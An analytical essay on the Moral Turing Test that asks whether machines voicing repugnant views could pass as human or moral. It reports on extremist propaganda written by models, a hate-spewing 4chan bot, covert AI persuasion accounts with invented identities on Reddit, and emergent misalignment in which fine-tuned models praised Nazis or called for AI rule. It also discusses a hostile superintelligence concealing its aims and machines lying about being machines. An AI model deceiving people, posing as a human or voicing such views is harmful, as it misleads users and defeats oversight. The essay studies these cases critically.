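None of these personas included a moral outlook, so we cannot assume the same rates for a machine that defends extermination. However, Jones and Bergen's online participants were more likely than the students to use social and emotional tactics, such as asking a respondent to say something taboo. Such a request presumably appeals to judges who expect a machine to refuse, so a machine that complied would look more human for having said something offensive.

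Segersven and Henttonen argue that a Turing test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Extremist movements also have their own vocabulary and shared experiences, so a judge who knows a movement well might detect a machine that would fool an outsider.

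### Readers who know the extremists

CREST's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide from a British center for research on security threats, describes the nearest thing to a controlled test, two surveys by Baele, Naserian and Katz. They had a language model write paragraphs in the style of magazines published by the terrorist group ISIS, and posts in the style of incel forums, whose members are men who typically blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. The judges were academics who had published peer-reviewed analyses of such language.

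In the first task, the experts separated extremist passages from others without knowing that a machine had written some of them. They attributed the fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS in 87% of judgments and the genuine ones in 86%. In the second task, they knew that some passages came from a machine, but they did only slightly better than guessing and expressed little confidence in their answers.

This is close to an experiment that compares an extremist machine with a person who shares its view. The genuine passages came from people who held the view, so the judges could not identify the machine by its hateful content. The judges were also experts, with more relevant knowledge than an ordinary participant would have. However, they were deciding whether a passage of propaganda belonged to a movement, which is different from judging an answer to a moral question, and they could not question the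 writer.

CREST reports that much of the model's text was unbelievable, and that most of the rest became credible only after someone familiar with the jargon made small corrections. Longer passages needed more correction. The guide does not say whether anyone corrected the passages used in the surveys. If someone did, the 87% partly reflects human editing. The experiment dates from 2022, and current models are far better at writing long, coherent passages.

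Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, studied milder material. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on replies from 16 Reddit forums, including partisan groups and communities devoted to conspiracy theories. Sixteen people then rated how human the replies to ten comments seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model averaged 3.87 when it also had instructions about the context, compared with 3.71 for the real replies.

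Pazzaglia and colleagues conclude that such comments are often indistinguishable from human ones. With only sixteen raters and ten human replies, the study supports little more than the claim that the model's replies were believable. The paper also gives two incompatible accounts of how the model was trained. However, the model's replies tended to become more extreme in polarized discussions, which is relevant to repugnant views.

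### A bot among people who shared its views

In 2022 the machine learning expert and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released a bot on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. According to The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022), people there share racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that Kilcher had trained the bot on 134.5 million posts written on the board over three and a half years.

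Kilcher ran several copies of the bot. The online magazine The Gradient reported that they made more than 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 in one 24-hour period, or about one every six seconds. Many users were confused at first, but they soon concluded from the frequency of the posts all over the board that they were dealing with a bot.

The first bot's profile showed the flag of the Seychelles, and users disagreed at first about who was posting. The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale* reports that some suspected a bot while others blamed undercover government officials. Those who suspected officials had noticed something odd, but they still took the author for a human and doubted only the author's sincerity.

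The number of posts exposed the bot, but a judge in a Moral Turing Test would read only a few answers and never learn how many the machine had posted elsewhere. The content of the bot's posts seems to have been less of a clue, because the board was already full of hateful posts. A bot that calmly defended equal rights might have attracted more attention there.

Still, this is weak evidence that the individual posts would pass. Nobody showed users a bot's post beside a person's and recorded their guesses. People skim anonymous forums, and a post that draws no comment may have gone unread. But the bot did post among people who voice extreme views, and no researcher corrected its text. In 2016, Twitter users turned Microsoft's chatbot Tay into a right-wing extremist in less than a day, and Microsoft withdrew it. Tay is not evidence that a machine can pass as human, because everyone knew it was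 a machine.

### Invented identities on Reddit

On the forum r/changemyview, people post opinions for others to argue against. In April 2025 its moderators announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-generated comments there. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*), so the moderators learned of it only after it had ended.

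The bots wrote more than a thousand comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots' invented identities included a survivor of sexual assault, a counselor for trauma victims and a Black opponent of the Black Lives Matter movement. Sources disagree about the number of accounts. Willison writes of dozens, while heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gives 13, the figure in the researchers' own post.

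The research team posted the AI comments for four months without disclosing their source, which suggests that the comments could pass as human in everyday reading. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, so readers had some reason to assume they were arguing with people. But nobody asked readers whether they thought the comments were human, and those who had doubts may have kept quiet. Opposition to Black Lives Matter is also a common political opinion, not a repugnant view in the sense used here. Members of the team reviewed the comments before posting them and would presumably have blocked any that defended extermination.

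The invented identities are the most instructive part because a life story can make an unexpected opinion understandable. For instance, a machine voicing hatred of a group could claim that a member of that group once robbed it.

The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation and objected that users had not consented to it. They pointed out that OpenAI had run experiments with data from the same forum without experimenting on unwitting people, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, considered legal action and called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed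 the risks.

The university stood by its approval but indicated that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers decided not to publish their results. Kilcher's bot drew similar criticism. Researchers can find unsuspecting judges without deceiving a whole forum. The experts in CREST's first task did not know about the machine, but they were taking part in a survey.

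### Speaking for a view one rejects

In an *ideological Turing test*, a term from the economist Bryan Caplan, a person tries to pass as a holder of a view they reject. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* gives the example of Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs. In 1978 he posed as a white supremacist on the telephone, and the real white supremacists of the Ku Klux Klan believed him and let him join. A white partner went to the meetings in his place.

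The same article describes an experiment in which 902 Democrats and Republicans wrote at least 100 words about why they belonged to their party. The researchers assigned some of them to pretend they belonged to the other party. Another 746 partisans tried to tell the real statements from the fake ones and did no better than chance, even when the writer claimed to be from their own party. A statistical program was right about 70% of the time, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed. The readers could not question the writers, and doing so might have exposed more of the pretenders.

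Both cases support the premise that a respondent needs only the right words, but the respondents were people. In the party experiment, people wrote all the statements, and GPT-4 served only as an extra judge, which misclassified too many of the fakes as genuine. No published study seems to have run the ideological Turing test with a language model as the pretender. Anthropic wants its model Claude to be able to pass the test for "most viewpoints", by describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. This is a goal rather than a measured result, and "most" leaves room to exclude some views.

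In the closest experiment with a model, GPT-4 Turbo impersonated British public figures. *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Steffen Herbold and three colleagues took 520 audience questions from the BBC debate program Question Time, along with the answers of 112 politicians and other guests. The model answered the same questions in the role of the same guests. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the model's answers as more authentic than the real ones, even when they saw the two side by side.

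The guests spoke live, sometimes to a hostile audience, and often dodged the question, while the model had instructions to answer directly. Its advantage may therefore come from tidier prose. More importantly, the model sometimes got the guests' views wrong. In about half of cases, participants thought the real and imitated answers said different things. The researchers examined some of these cases and found that in about 26% of them the model had taken an entirely different position from the guest. If the examined cases were typical, roughly one imitation in eight misrepresented the guest's view, yet readers as a group still found the imitations more authentic.

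A respondent can therefore seem genuine even if it gets the speaker's view wrong, at least to readers who don't know the speaker's record. Herbold and colleagues leave open whether people would still believe the model if it invented extreme positions, which is the question that matters most for repugnant views.

The table ranks the cases by how near they come to a Moral Turing Test with repugnant answers.

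| Case | Content | Human comparison | What the judges did | How near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys (CREST) | Extremist propaganda | Genuine propaganda | Sorted passages by movement; knew about the machine in the second task | Nearest |
| Jones and Bergen | Ordinary conversation | A person in the same game | Picked out the human | Right procedure, wrong content |
| Pazzaglia and colleagues | Partisan replies | Real replies | Rated how human each reply seemed | Partial |
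| 4chan bot | Posts modeled on a hateful board | None arranged | Became suspicious on their own | Partial |
| Question Time | Mainstream politics | Real answers | Rated authenticity, unaware of the machine | Distant |
| Zurich experiment | Contested opinions | None arranged | Replied to comments, unaware of the machine | Distant |

### Praise for Nazis and calls for machine rule

In all these cases, someone wanted the machine to resemble a particular kind of person, but a model can also start to voice extreme views without being asked to imitate an extremist. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small set of examples) can have this effect even when the examples have nothing to do with politics. Models they had trained to write insecure computer code sometimes praised Nazis or said that AI should rule over humans.

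Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misbehavior as broad but uneven across questions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, in one test, none of a Llama model's answers were misaligned before it was trained on risky financial data, and about 41% were afterwards.

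Nobody seems to have asked judges whether such answers come from a person, but the two kinds of answer would probably fare differently. Some people do praise Nazis, so judges could believe that a person wrote such praise, just as they could with the extremist machine's endorsement of extermination. Either answer would still look suspicious beside one from a randomly chosen human comparator.

Whether a call for machine rule sounds human depends more on its wording. "A computer couldn't do worse than this government" sounds like a person fed up with politicians. In "Humans are inferior and should obey us", the word "us" reveals that the speaker is a machine. Even without "us", the sentence would be strange from a human, who would be demanding their own subjection, much as Hare's fanatic accepts his own death. A judge who knows that one respondent is a machine also has an obvious explanation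 for why it would want machines in charge.

A respondent who gave both answers would be even harder to mistake for a person. The Nazis wanted power for their own nation and race, so a judge would struggle to see why an admirer of theirs wanted to give power to software. Inconsistent answers would be another clue that the respondent was a machine. If 41% of answers were misaligned and each answer were independent of the others, about 92% of sets of five would mix misaligned answers with ordinary ones. A model may be more consistent in a real conversation, where its earlier answers are part of its input, but a respondent who praised Hitler and then gave thoughtful advice about refugees would puzzle most judges.

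Kilcher's bot learned from people whose hatreds often go together, so its posts would probably pass as human more easily than the answers of a model that became hateful as a side effect of learning to write bad code.

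## Can the test be changed so that repugnant views fail?

An experimenter who wants hateful machines to fail can change the judge's question, choose different comparators, choose different judges, or list answers that automatically fail a machine. Each change excludes some machines that pass the first version of the test, but each also requires somebody to apply a moral standard, which Allen, Varner and Zinser had hoped to avoid.

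### Asking which respondent is less moral

The extremist machine clearly fails the comparative version of the test, in which judges say which respondent is less moral, because judges who are appalled by an answer can now act on their reaction. If 2% of people think it permissible to exterminate a minority, about 98 judges in 100 will rank the machine below a comparator who disagrees with it.

The mimic, which endorses extermination 2% of the time, still passes. In about two pairs out of 100, only the mimic endorses it, and in just as many, only the comparator does, so judges have no reason to rank the machine below people in general.

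Allen, Varner and Zinser themselves worried that matching people might be too low a standard, because people often behave badly. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, restates the worry and argues that we can expect more of machines because they do not face human temptations and engineers can program them never to act out of greed, lust or revenge. That was easier to believe of hand-written programs than of language models, which learn from human writing. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) also suggests that machines may have to meet higher standards than people.

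Setting the pass mark above average human behavior need not violate fair play in Estrada's sense, because the same mark can apply to people. People hold one another to standards that many of them fail to meet, and a machine that met those standards would never give the mimic's hateful answers.

Allen and his co-authors also worried that a good average could hide a grave failure. For example, a test might have 99 questions about whether to return an overpayment and one about how to treat a minority. The machine returns every overpayment, while the comparators return 70% of them, so the machine does better in about 30 pairs. On the last question it endorses exterminating the minority and does worse. It still passes the test, having won about 30 pairs and lost one.

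Gerdes and Øhrstrøm want a machine that is unfailingly more moral than people, which suggests a stricter rule under which a machine fails if it loses even one comparison. This rule would fail the machine in the example, but in a long test it would also fail most good machines, because judges make mistakes. If judges wrongly ranked a blameless machine lower in 2% of comparisons, it would have only about a 13% chance of passing a test of 100 comparisons.

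The experimenter could instead give more weight to more serious failures. Someone would then have to decide how many good answers about returning an overpayment make up for one endorsement of extermination. If no number is enough, the experimenter has in effect started a list of answers that always fail the test.

### When the judges share the prejudice

The comparative version works against the extremist machine because hardly any judges agree with it, but many prejudices are far more common. Suppose the question is whether a landlord should accept a tenant from a despised minority who can pay the rent. One machine answers, "Yes, their money is as good as anyone's." Another answers, "No. He owes it to the neighbors to keep those people out." If 60 of 100 judges share the second machine's prejudice and the majority decides, the second machine's answer prevails.

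The prejudiced machine passes when the experimenter compares it with a fair-minded person, because 60 judges call the person less moral and 40 call the machine less moral. The fair machine fails when the experimenter compares it with a prejudiced person, because 60 judges call the machine less moral. If the judges had been guessing, 60 or more would have voted against the machine less than 3% of the time, so the failure is unlikely to be due to chance.

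A prejudiced machine can pass without majority support if the experimenter follows the usual statistical convention. Under that convention, a machine fails only if judges call it the less moral one significantly more often than they would by chance. With 100 judges and no ties, a machine fails only if it gets at least 59 votes against it, so the prejudiced machine passes whenever 42 or more judges share its view.

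Prejudice is also hard to see in a description of a single action. A landlord who turns down one applicant may have had a good reason. A judge can see the prejudice only after learning that he has turned down every applicant from the same group. Judges who are shown isolated pairs of actions will miss it, even if none of them is prejudiced.

Aharoni and colleagues found higher ratings for GPT-4, but this result does not show how well the comparative version of the test handles hateful views, because the scenarios gave respondents little occasion to express any. The experiment also included no dialogue, so judges could not follow up a good answer about robbery with a question about immigrants.

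### Choosing better people to imitate

An experimenter can also keep the original question of which respondent is the machine but change which humans the machine is compared with. The entire range of human values includes those of people who advocate extermination. The experimenter can exclude these people by choosing only humans whose values fall within the normal range that most people respect. A machine then has to resemble the chosen humans to pass.

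In the best case, no comparator would ever endorse extermination, and this change corrects two faults. The best judge identifies the extremist machine every time. The decent machine could previously fail a long test because it never endorsed extermination. Now it matches its comparators exactly on this question, so the judge can only guess, however many answers there are.

But the experimenter must tell the judges that the human answers come from widely respected people. A judge who still asks whether a person could have given an answer will accept a hateful one. Judges who know the source will look for answers that a respected person would not give, and they would reject many human beings on the same grounds.

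Respect is also a poor guide to whether someone's moral views are decent. Jonathan Edwards, whose morality Bennett considered worse than Himmler's, was a widely respected theologian. Tolmeijer and colleagues (*Implementations in Machine Ethics*, 2020) point out that until about 150 years ago, people in large parts of the world broadly agreed that slavery was morally acceptable. A reference population of respected planters and clergymen from a slave state would have included many defenders of slavery, and to match them, a machine would have had to defend it about as often as they did.

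The experimenter could choose people for their actions instead of their reputation, for example by recruiting people who have risked their lives to protect strangers from persecution. This would probably exclude most advocates of extermination. But the experimenter would have to decide which conduct is admirable, and so would be relying on a moral standard before the test began.

The "normal range" also excludes harmless but unusual views, such as those of someone who gives away nearly all their income or who thinks it wrong to kill insects. If judges can recognize a machine by its concern for insects, its makers have a reason to remove that concern, though a machine without such values need not stop other people from living by them.

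### Choosing better judges

If prejudiced judges are the problem, the experimenter could replace them. Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss using experts in ethics to avoid relying on a majority that may be mistaken or self-serving. Experts have practice in noticing when an argument applies a different rule to one group, so they might recognize the flaw in the prejudiced landlord's appeal to his neighbors.

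The same survey objects that experts are sometimes deeply divided over fundamental moral issues, and that critics question whether these experts have any special expertise. Aristotle's example is a reason for some caution, since he would have been an obvious choice for a panel of ethicists in ancient Greece and he defended slavery.

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, recruited such a panel of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi for an early comparison of GPT-4 with Appiah. They paid the experts $250 each, compared with $15 for judges recruited online. All but three of the academics were from outside the United States, to avoid readers of Appiah's column rather than to represent different cultures.

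The experts chose GPT-4's advice slightly less often than the online judges did, but chance easily explains the difference. The questions also concerned problems such as reselling Taylor Swift tickets at a large profit. Terwiesch and Meincke therefore showed that researchers can assemble a panel of experts, but their results give no reason to think the panel would catch prejudices that the public misses.

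A panel drawn from several cultures has a clearer advantage, because people in different places despise different groups. Suppose the experimenter recruits 20 judges from each of five societies. In each society, 60% of people are prejudiced against a local minority that people in the other four have nothing against. When the landlord question concerns one of these minorities, 12 of the 100 judges share the prejudice. The other 88 call the prejudiced machine less moral, so it fails the test.

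This works only for local prejudices. If 60% of people in all five societies look down on women, the panel again contains 60 prejudiced judges. The UNDP data on wife-beating suggest that some harsh views are widespread.

The result also depends on how the experimenter combines the votes. A simple majority of the whole panel would pass the fair machine in the landlord example. But an experimenter who wanted to respect every culture might let the majority in any one society reject a machine. The society with the local prejudice could then fail the fair machine, even though 88 of the 100 judges agreed with the machine.

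### A list of answers that always fail

The remaining repair is to add a short list of answers that fail a machine no matter how human they sound or how highly the judges rate them. The list might contain only one item, endorsing the killing of people because they belong to an ethnic or religious group.

The floor catches machines that the other repairs miss. The extremist machine fails at once, even if all the judges and comparators share its view. The machine that returned every overpayment but endorsed extermination fails despite its good average. The mimic may go undetected in a single conversation, but an experimenter who asks it about extermination in 100 separate conversations has about an 87% chance of catching it.

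However, a floor conflicts with exact imitation. If the comparators come from the general population, a machine would fail if it gave the forbidden answer, but in a long enough test it would also fail if it never did. To avoid this, the experimenter has to remove the comparators' forbidden answers too, or combine the floor with the comparative version, which allows a machine to be better than people.

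Somebody has to judge how the list applies in unclear cases. A machine can explain what Himmler believed without endorsing it, even if some of its sentences would look monstrous out of context. If it says a minority "must disappear from this country by any means", most readers will understand this as a call for killing, even though killing isn't mentioned. A developer who knows the exact wording of the list can also train a machine to give answers that fall just outside it.

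No list will be complete either. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm argue that any formal system of moral reasoning will have unacceptable consequences in some situation, because nobody can describe every relevant fact and rule in advance. This is a serious objection to a complete moral code for machines, but a weaker one to a minimum standard. An examiner can fail a driver for running a red light even if the driving test doesn't cover every kind of bad driving.

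### Does relying on a moral standard defeat the repairs?

All the repairs bring back a moral standard, although different people supply it.

| Repair | Who supplies the moral standard | A hateful machine that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative version | The judges | One whose prejudice enough judges share |
| Respected comparators | Whoever decides who counts as respected | One that shares the prejudices of respected people |
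| Selected judges | Whoever picks the panel | One whose prejudice is common among the panel |
| Floor | Whoever writes the list | One whose view is not on the list |

This does not defeat the repairs, because the test's stated aim, in the passage that *Taking Turing by Surprise?* quotes from the 2000 paper, is "to bypass disagreements about ethical standards", not to do without moral standards altogether. The test can still use standards on which people agree. Utilitarians and Kantians can both condemn extermination, as they can the stabbing in Allen's train example, so an experimenter can add extermination to the list without deciding whose reasons are best.

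The law offers some evidence of such agreement. More than 150 states have joined the Genocide Convention of 1948, which requires them to punish direct and public incitement to genocide. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider law as a standard for machines in general and find it too limited, because it does not cover most everyday questions. For example, lying is usually legal, but people would be outraged by machines that constantly deceived them. This limitation matters less for a floor, which has to cover only the gravest cases.

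In the running example, two people in 100 reject the ban on endorsing extermination, and they could complain that the experimenter has taken sides. The experimenter has, but only against a view that almost everyone else condemns, whereas choosing Kant over Bentham would mean taking sides against a large share of thoughtful people.

A philosopher could also invent a case in which a utilitarian would have to approve of killing a whole group, perhaps because its members carry a disease that will otherwise kill everyone. The item on the list does not cover this case, because the reason for the killing is the disease, not the group's identity. Utilitarians would again dispute an item that banned endorsing any mass killing, whatever the reason, so agreement depends on careful wording.

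It also depends on keeping the list short. Hardly anyone would object to adding slavery, but more people would object to adding wife-beating, judging by the UNDP figures. Tolmeijer and colleagues list abortion, euthanasia and same-sex relations as topics on which Americans are roughly divided, and a floor that included a position on any of these would bring back the disagreement in full. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), which proposes a way for people to challenge machines' moral decisions, faces the same difficulty because the challengers may rely on different ethical theories.

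The repairs defeat one of the test's original purposes, detecting moral agents. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* lists the ability *not* to do the right thing among the requirements for moral agency, but an agent that used this ability to praise extermination would fail a test with a floor.

### What would have happened to the abolitionists?

A test that fails machines for holding condemned views can also fail a machine that is right when most people are wrong. In the landlord example, the fair machine failed because it was less prejudiced than its judges.

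Abolitionists were once in the same position in much of the United States. If someone had run the repaired tests in a slave state in 1840 on a machine that said people should help slaves escape, judges in the comparative version would have called such help theft, as Huckleberry Finn did. Few people in the reference population of respected citizens would have agreed with the machine. A panel of local clergymen and professors might well have rejected its view. The authorities could even have put that view on a list of forbidden answers, since several Southern states had made it a crime to circulate abolitionist writings.

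An abolitionist could keep arguing even if a machine that agreed with him failed the test. But if developers trained their machines to pass, people who consulted those machines would hear the majority's view, and reformers' arguments would be harder to find.

Judges could also mark down views that are neither hateful nor ahead of their time. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm discuss a scene from the film *I, Robot* in which a robot rescues a detective from a river and lets a 12-year-old girl drown, because it has calculated that he is more likely to survive. They think people could be right to reject this choice. A utilitarian could defend it, and they say some followers of duty-based ethics could too. Judges who would have tried to save the girl would rank the robot below a person who did so, although reasonable people disagree about the case.

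The floor is the least likely to exclude moral dissenters, provided that it forbids only calls for grave harm. Abolitionists mostly asked people to stop harming others, so a ban on endorsing extermination would not have excluded them. It also would not exclude someone today who says that killing animals for food is murder, however few people agree. The comparative version does not protect dissenters, because judges can mark a machine down for any view they dislike.

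A rule that forbids only calls for harm could still exclude some reformers. Some abolitionists supported armed revolt, and a broad ban on endorsing violence would have excluded them along with the people they were fighting. People also disagree about whose harm counts. An opponent of abortion thinks it kills a person, while a defender thinks banning it gravely harms women, so each could ask for the other's view to be forbidden.

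Gerdes and Øhrstrøm expect any formal account of ethics to need revision when it is applied to real cases, and the people who set a floor could likewise review it every few years. This would help if they had included something by mistake. But they would still revise it by the standards of their own time, as legislators in the slave states did when they extended their bans to abolitionist writings.

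A floor with few enough prohibitions to let reformers pass will also let much ordinary bigotry pass. The machine that told the landlord to keep a minority out would pass because it did not call for anyone's death. Adding housing discrimination to the list would make the machine fail, but 60 of the 100 judges in that example would vote against the addition if their approval were required.

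## What can an imitation test still be used for?

Whatever version of the test is used, some machines will pass it, and philosophers disagree about what passing proves. Bohn defends the Moral Turing Test as a good *sufficiency* test, meaning that a machine that passes acts morally, though one that fails may also act morally.

If Bohn's claim is meant to hold without exception, a single machine that passed without acting morally would refute it. Whether the extremist machine is such a counterexample when its comparator shares its view depends on what "acting morally" means. Antipov connects Bohn's claim with the capacity to be a moral agent, which requires enough autonomy to choose between actions. On that reading, the machine's hatred is no evidence against Bohn, because hateful people are moral agents too. Only a machine that passed without being a moral agent would be a counterexample.

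### When the judge is fooled

Proudfoot replied to Bohn in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024). Antipov says the problem is false positives, since a machine may pass through its programmer's cunning or the judge's gullibility.

Turing's own test seems to have the same weakness, but Proudfoot's earlier paper, *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, suggests a reason to treat the two tests differently. It starts from a chess experiment that Turing described in 1948 and had tried in a rougher form. A weak player faces either another weak player or a "paper machine", a person following a written chess program with pencil and paper. The player may find it hard to tell which one they are facing. Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. A player who had worked out the program's rules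 might see no intelligence in it, while another player still did.

Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" for this reason. Proudfoot concludes that, for Turing, whether a machine thinks depends partly on how people respond to it. *Deceptive Appearances* (Wheeler 2020) discusses this as a *response-dependence* view of intelligence. Being funny is a more familiar property that depends on people's responses. If audiences everywhere laugh at a joke, it makes little sense to say that it isn't funny.

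If a judge's response helps to settle whether a machine is intelligent, a judge who takes a machine for an intelligent human has not simply made a mistake. But goodness doesn't depend on the judge's response. A swindler doesn't become honest when his victims trust him, and the extremist machine doesn't become decent when a judge takes it for a person. False positives would therefore be a more serious problem for a moral test than for Turing's.

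Some philosophers think that morality depends on responses, so that an act is wrong if suitable observers would disapprove of it. The first version of the test doesn't record disapproval, because its judges only guess who wrote an answer. The comparative version does record moral reactions, but someone has to decide which observers are suitable.

Moral agency is a harder case than goodness. In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, Proudfoot returns to the response-dependence reading and argues that it has implications for Turing's view of free will. Many philosophers consider free will necessary for moral responsibility. If having free will depended partly on how observers respond, Bohn's claim would be easier to defend as a claim about agency.

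Proudfoot's account also concerns a game in which the interrogator may ask about anything. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. Copeland found that some of Turing's remarks in a 1952 radio broadcast suggest an answer: nobody could build a machine with enough storage, and even if someone could, the machine would take years to reply.

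That answer works only if the judge is free to choose the questions. If a judge picks ten questions in a row, each from a list of 1,000, there are 10^30 possible sequences. If every judge uses the same ten questions, a programmer needs to store only ten answers.

A more modest claim would be that passing is good evidence that a machine is moral. Proudfoot attributes a similar view of Turing's test to James Moor, a philosopher of computing, who holds that later failures can outweigh an earlier success. Proudfoot rejects this as a reading of Turing because, if intelligence depends on observers, there is no independent fact to collect evidence about. Moor's approach suits a moral test better, since it lets us change our minds about a machine that passes and later recommends extermination.

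*In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (Bohn 2025) is a three-page reply to Proudfoot. Antipov reports that Bohn takes the test to detect artificial morality, not natural morality, and defines artificial morality as human morality reduced to machine-readable code. This makes some false positives less worrying, because a machine can have artificial morality without whatever inner life human morality involves. But it doesn't solve the problem of repugnant views, because a programmer could turn Himmler's principles into code just as they could Kant's, and the result would be an artificial morality in the descriptive sense.

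Antipov concludes that the test can show that a machine is ethically safe but cannot prove that it is a moral agent in the human sense. The first claim overstates what the original version of the test can show, because a machine that recommends extermination could pass it.

### Inspecting how the machine decides

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject imitation as a basis for evaluating machines. They object that it leaves room for deception, poor reasoning and inferior conduct.

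One of Antipov's examples shows how the test can reward deception. A judge asks, "Are you a machine?" The question isn't about morality, but a direct answer is either true or a lie. A machine that answers honestly fails, so it can pass only by lying or changing the subject. Even if the experimenter forbids the question, the machine still passes only by creating a false impression.

Poor reasoning can produce a good answer by luck. A machine might tell a nurse not to read a patient's diary only because the words "diary" and "private" often appear together in its training data. It might then give the same advice when a blind patient has asked the nurse to read the diary aloud.

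Imitating people can also make a machine behave worse than it could. If nurses check nine out of ten prescriptions for dangerous combinations, a hospital robot that imitated them would skip one in ten, even if it could check them all.

Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification. They want engineers to design a system whose decisions are transparent and follow from norms that it represents explicitly. A hospital robot that hands out medicine could store the rule "Do not give medicine to a patient who refuses it" and record each time it applies the rule. An inspector could read all the rules before the hospital used the robot. If its decisions depended on 12 yes-or-no facts, the inspector could also test all 4,096 combinations.

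Verification would make some repugnant views easier to find. If a program for choosing tenants contained a rule against a despised minority, an inspector would see the rule immediately, but a judge who read about one rejected applicant might suspect nothing. The inspector would still need a moral standard to object to the rule, though. An inspector who shared the prejudice could certify that the program was transparent and worked as its designers intended.

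A language model is much harder to verify because it has no comparable list of rules to read. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers can trace some causal links inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. Verification in Arnold and Scheutz's sense therefore works best for machines designed for it from the start.

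### Good answers with bad aims

In online discussions of the test, people object that a psychopath or a hostile superintelligence would pass. A psychopath may know exactly what other people consider wrong and condemn it convincingly without caring. A superintelligence might do the same while planning to harm people.

This deception objection is easy to confuse with the objection from repugnant views, since both concern a dangerous machine that passes the test. The hostile superintelligence has bad aims but gives answers that look good, whereas the extremist machine gives bad answers and may have no aims at all.

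The two machines also call for different remedies. A list of forbidden answers catches the extremist machine but not the hostile one, which hides its aims and will never give a forbidden answer. Inspecting how a machine makes decisions might expose hidden aims, but it is unnecessary for the extremist machine, whose answers already show that it favors extermination. The comparative version of the test stops the extremist machine if judges condemn its view, but it may favor the hostile machine, which can give more admirable answers than an ordinary person would.

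### Good answers without moral reasoning

A machine can also give good answers without any hidden aim, by repeating what people usually say. Haas and colleagues discuss this possibility in a 2026 *Nature* paper on evaluating moral competence in language models. They distinguish moral competence from moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers for whatever reason. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, that "you can perform well but not understand."

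What Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem* is described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) as the difficulty of finding out whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Stanford's lecture slides *Moral evaluations* include a photograph of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out the right number with a hoof by watching for small movements that questioners unknowingly made. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong.

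| Machine | Its answer about extermination | What is wrong with the machine | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | In favor | The view it voices | A judge who applies a moral standard |
| Hostile superintelligence | Against | Its hidden aims | Inspection of how it makes decisions |
| Facsimile | Against | It repeats familiar answers without weighing reasons | Unfamiliar or altered questions |

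Haas and colleagues want evaluators to expose a facsimile by writing questions that the models have never seen. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. The case presumably works because it superficially resembles incest, so a model that only matched patterns might condemn it for the wrong reason.

They also want evaluators to change both relevant and irrelevant details. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but most people accept it if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent respondent should change its verdict for the party but not for the day.

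The wording and format of a question should make no difference either. Haas and colleagues report a case in which models gave substantially different, sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. An imitation test that used only one format would not detect this inconsistency.

People might not do well on these tests either. In the Stanford slides, a student asks whether we could prove competence in humans by the same standard. Many people condemn theft because their parents did, and could not explain their view any better than a machine can. May doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

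### Do tests of competence exclude hateful views?

Most tests of moral competence still need a moral standard to exclude hateful views. Nobody disputes that the day of the week is morally irrelevant, but evaluators who change a victim's ethnicity have to decide that this is irrelevant too. Himmler would have called it relevant and scored a machine's answers accordingly. Evaluators can appeal to nearly universal agreement about ethnicity, but not about every detail they might change, such as whether the victim is a human or a pig.

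In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether a model's answers match human judgments. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) add that such evaluations usually give the model a scenario with the moral features already highlighted, and don't properly test whether it notices missing information. They propose scoring five abilities instead: identifying the relevant features, weighing them, explaining why they matter, combining them into a judgment, and recognizing gaps in the information.

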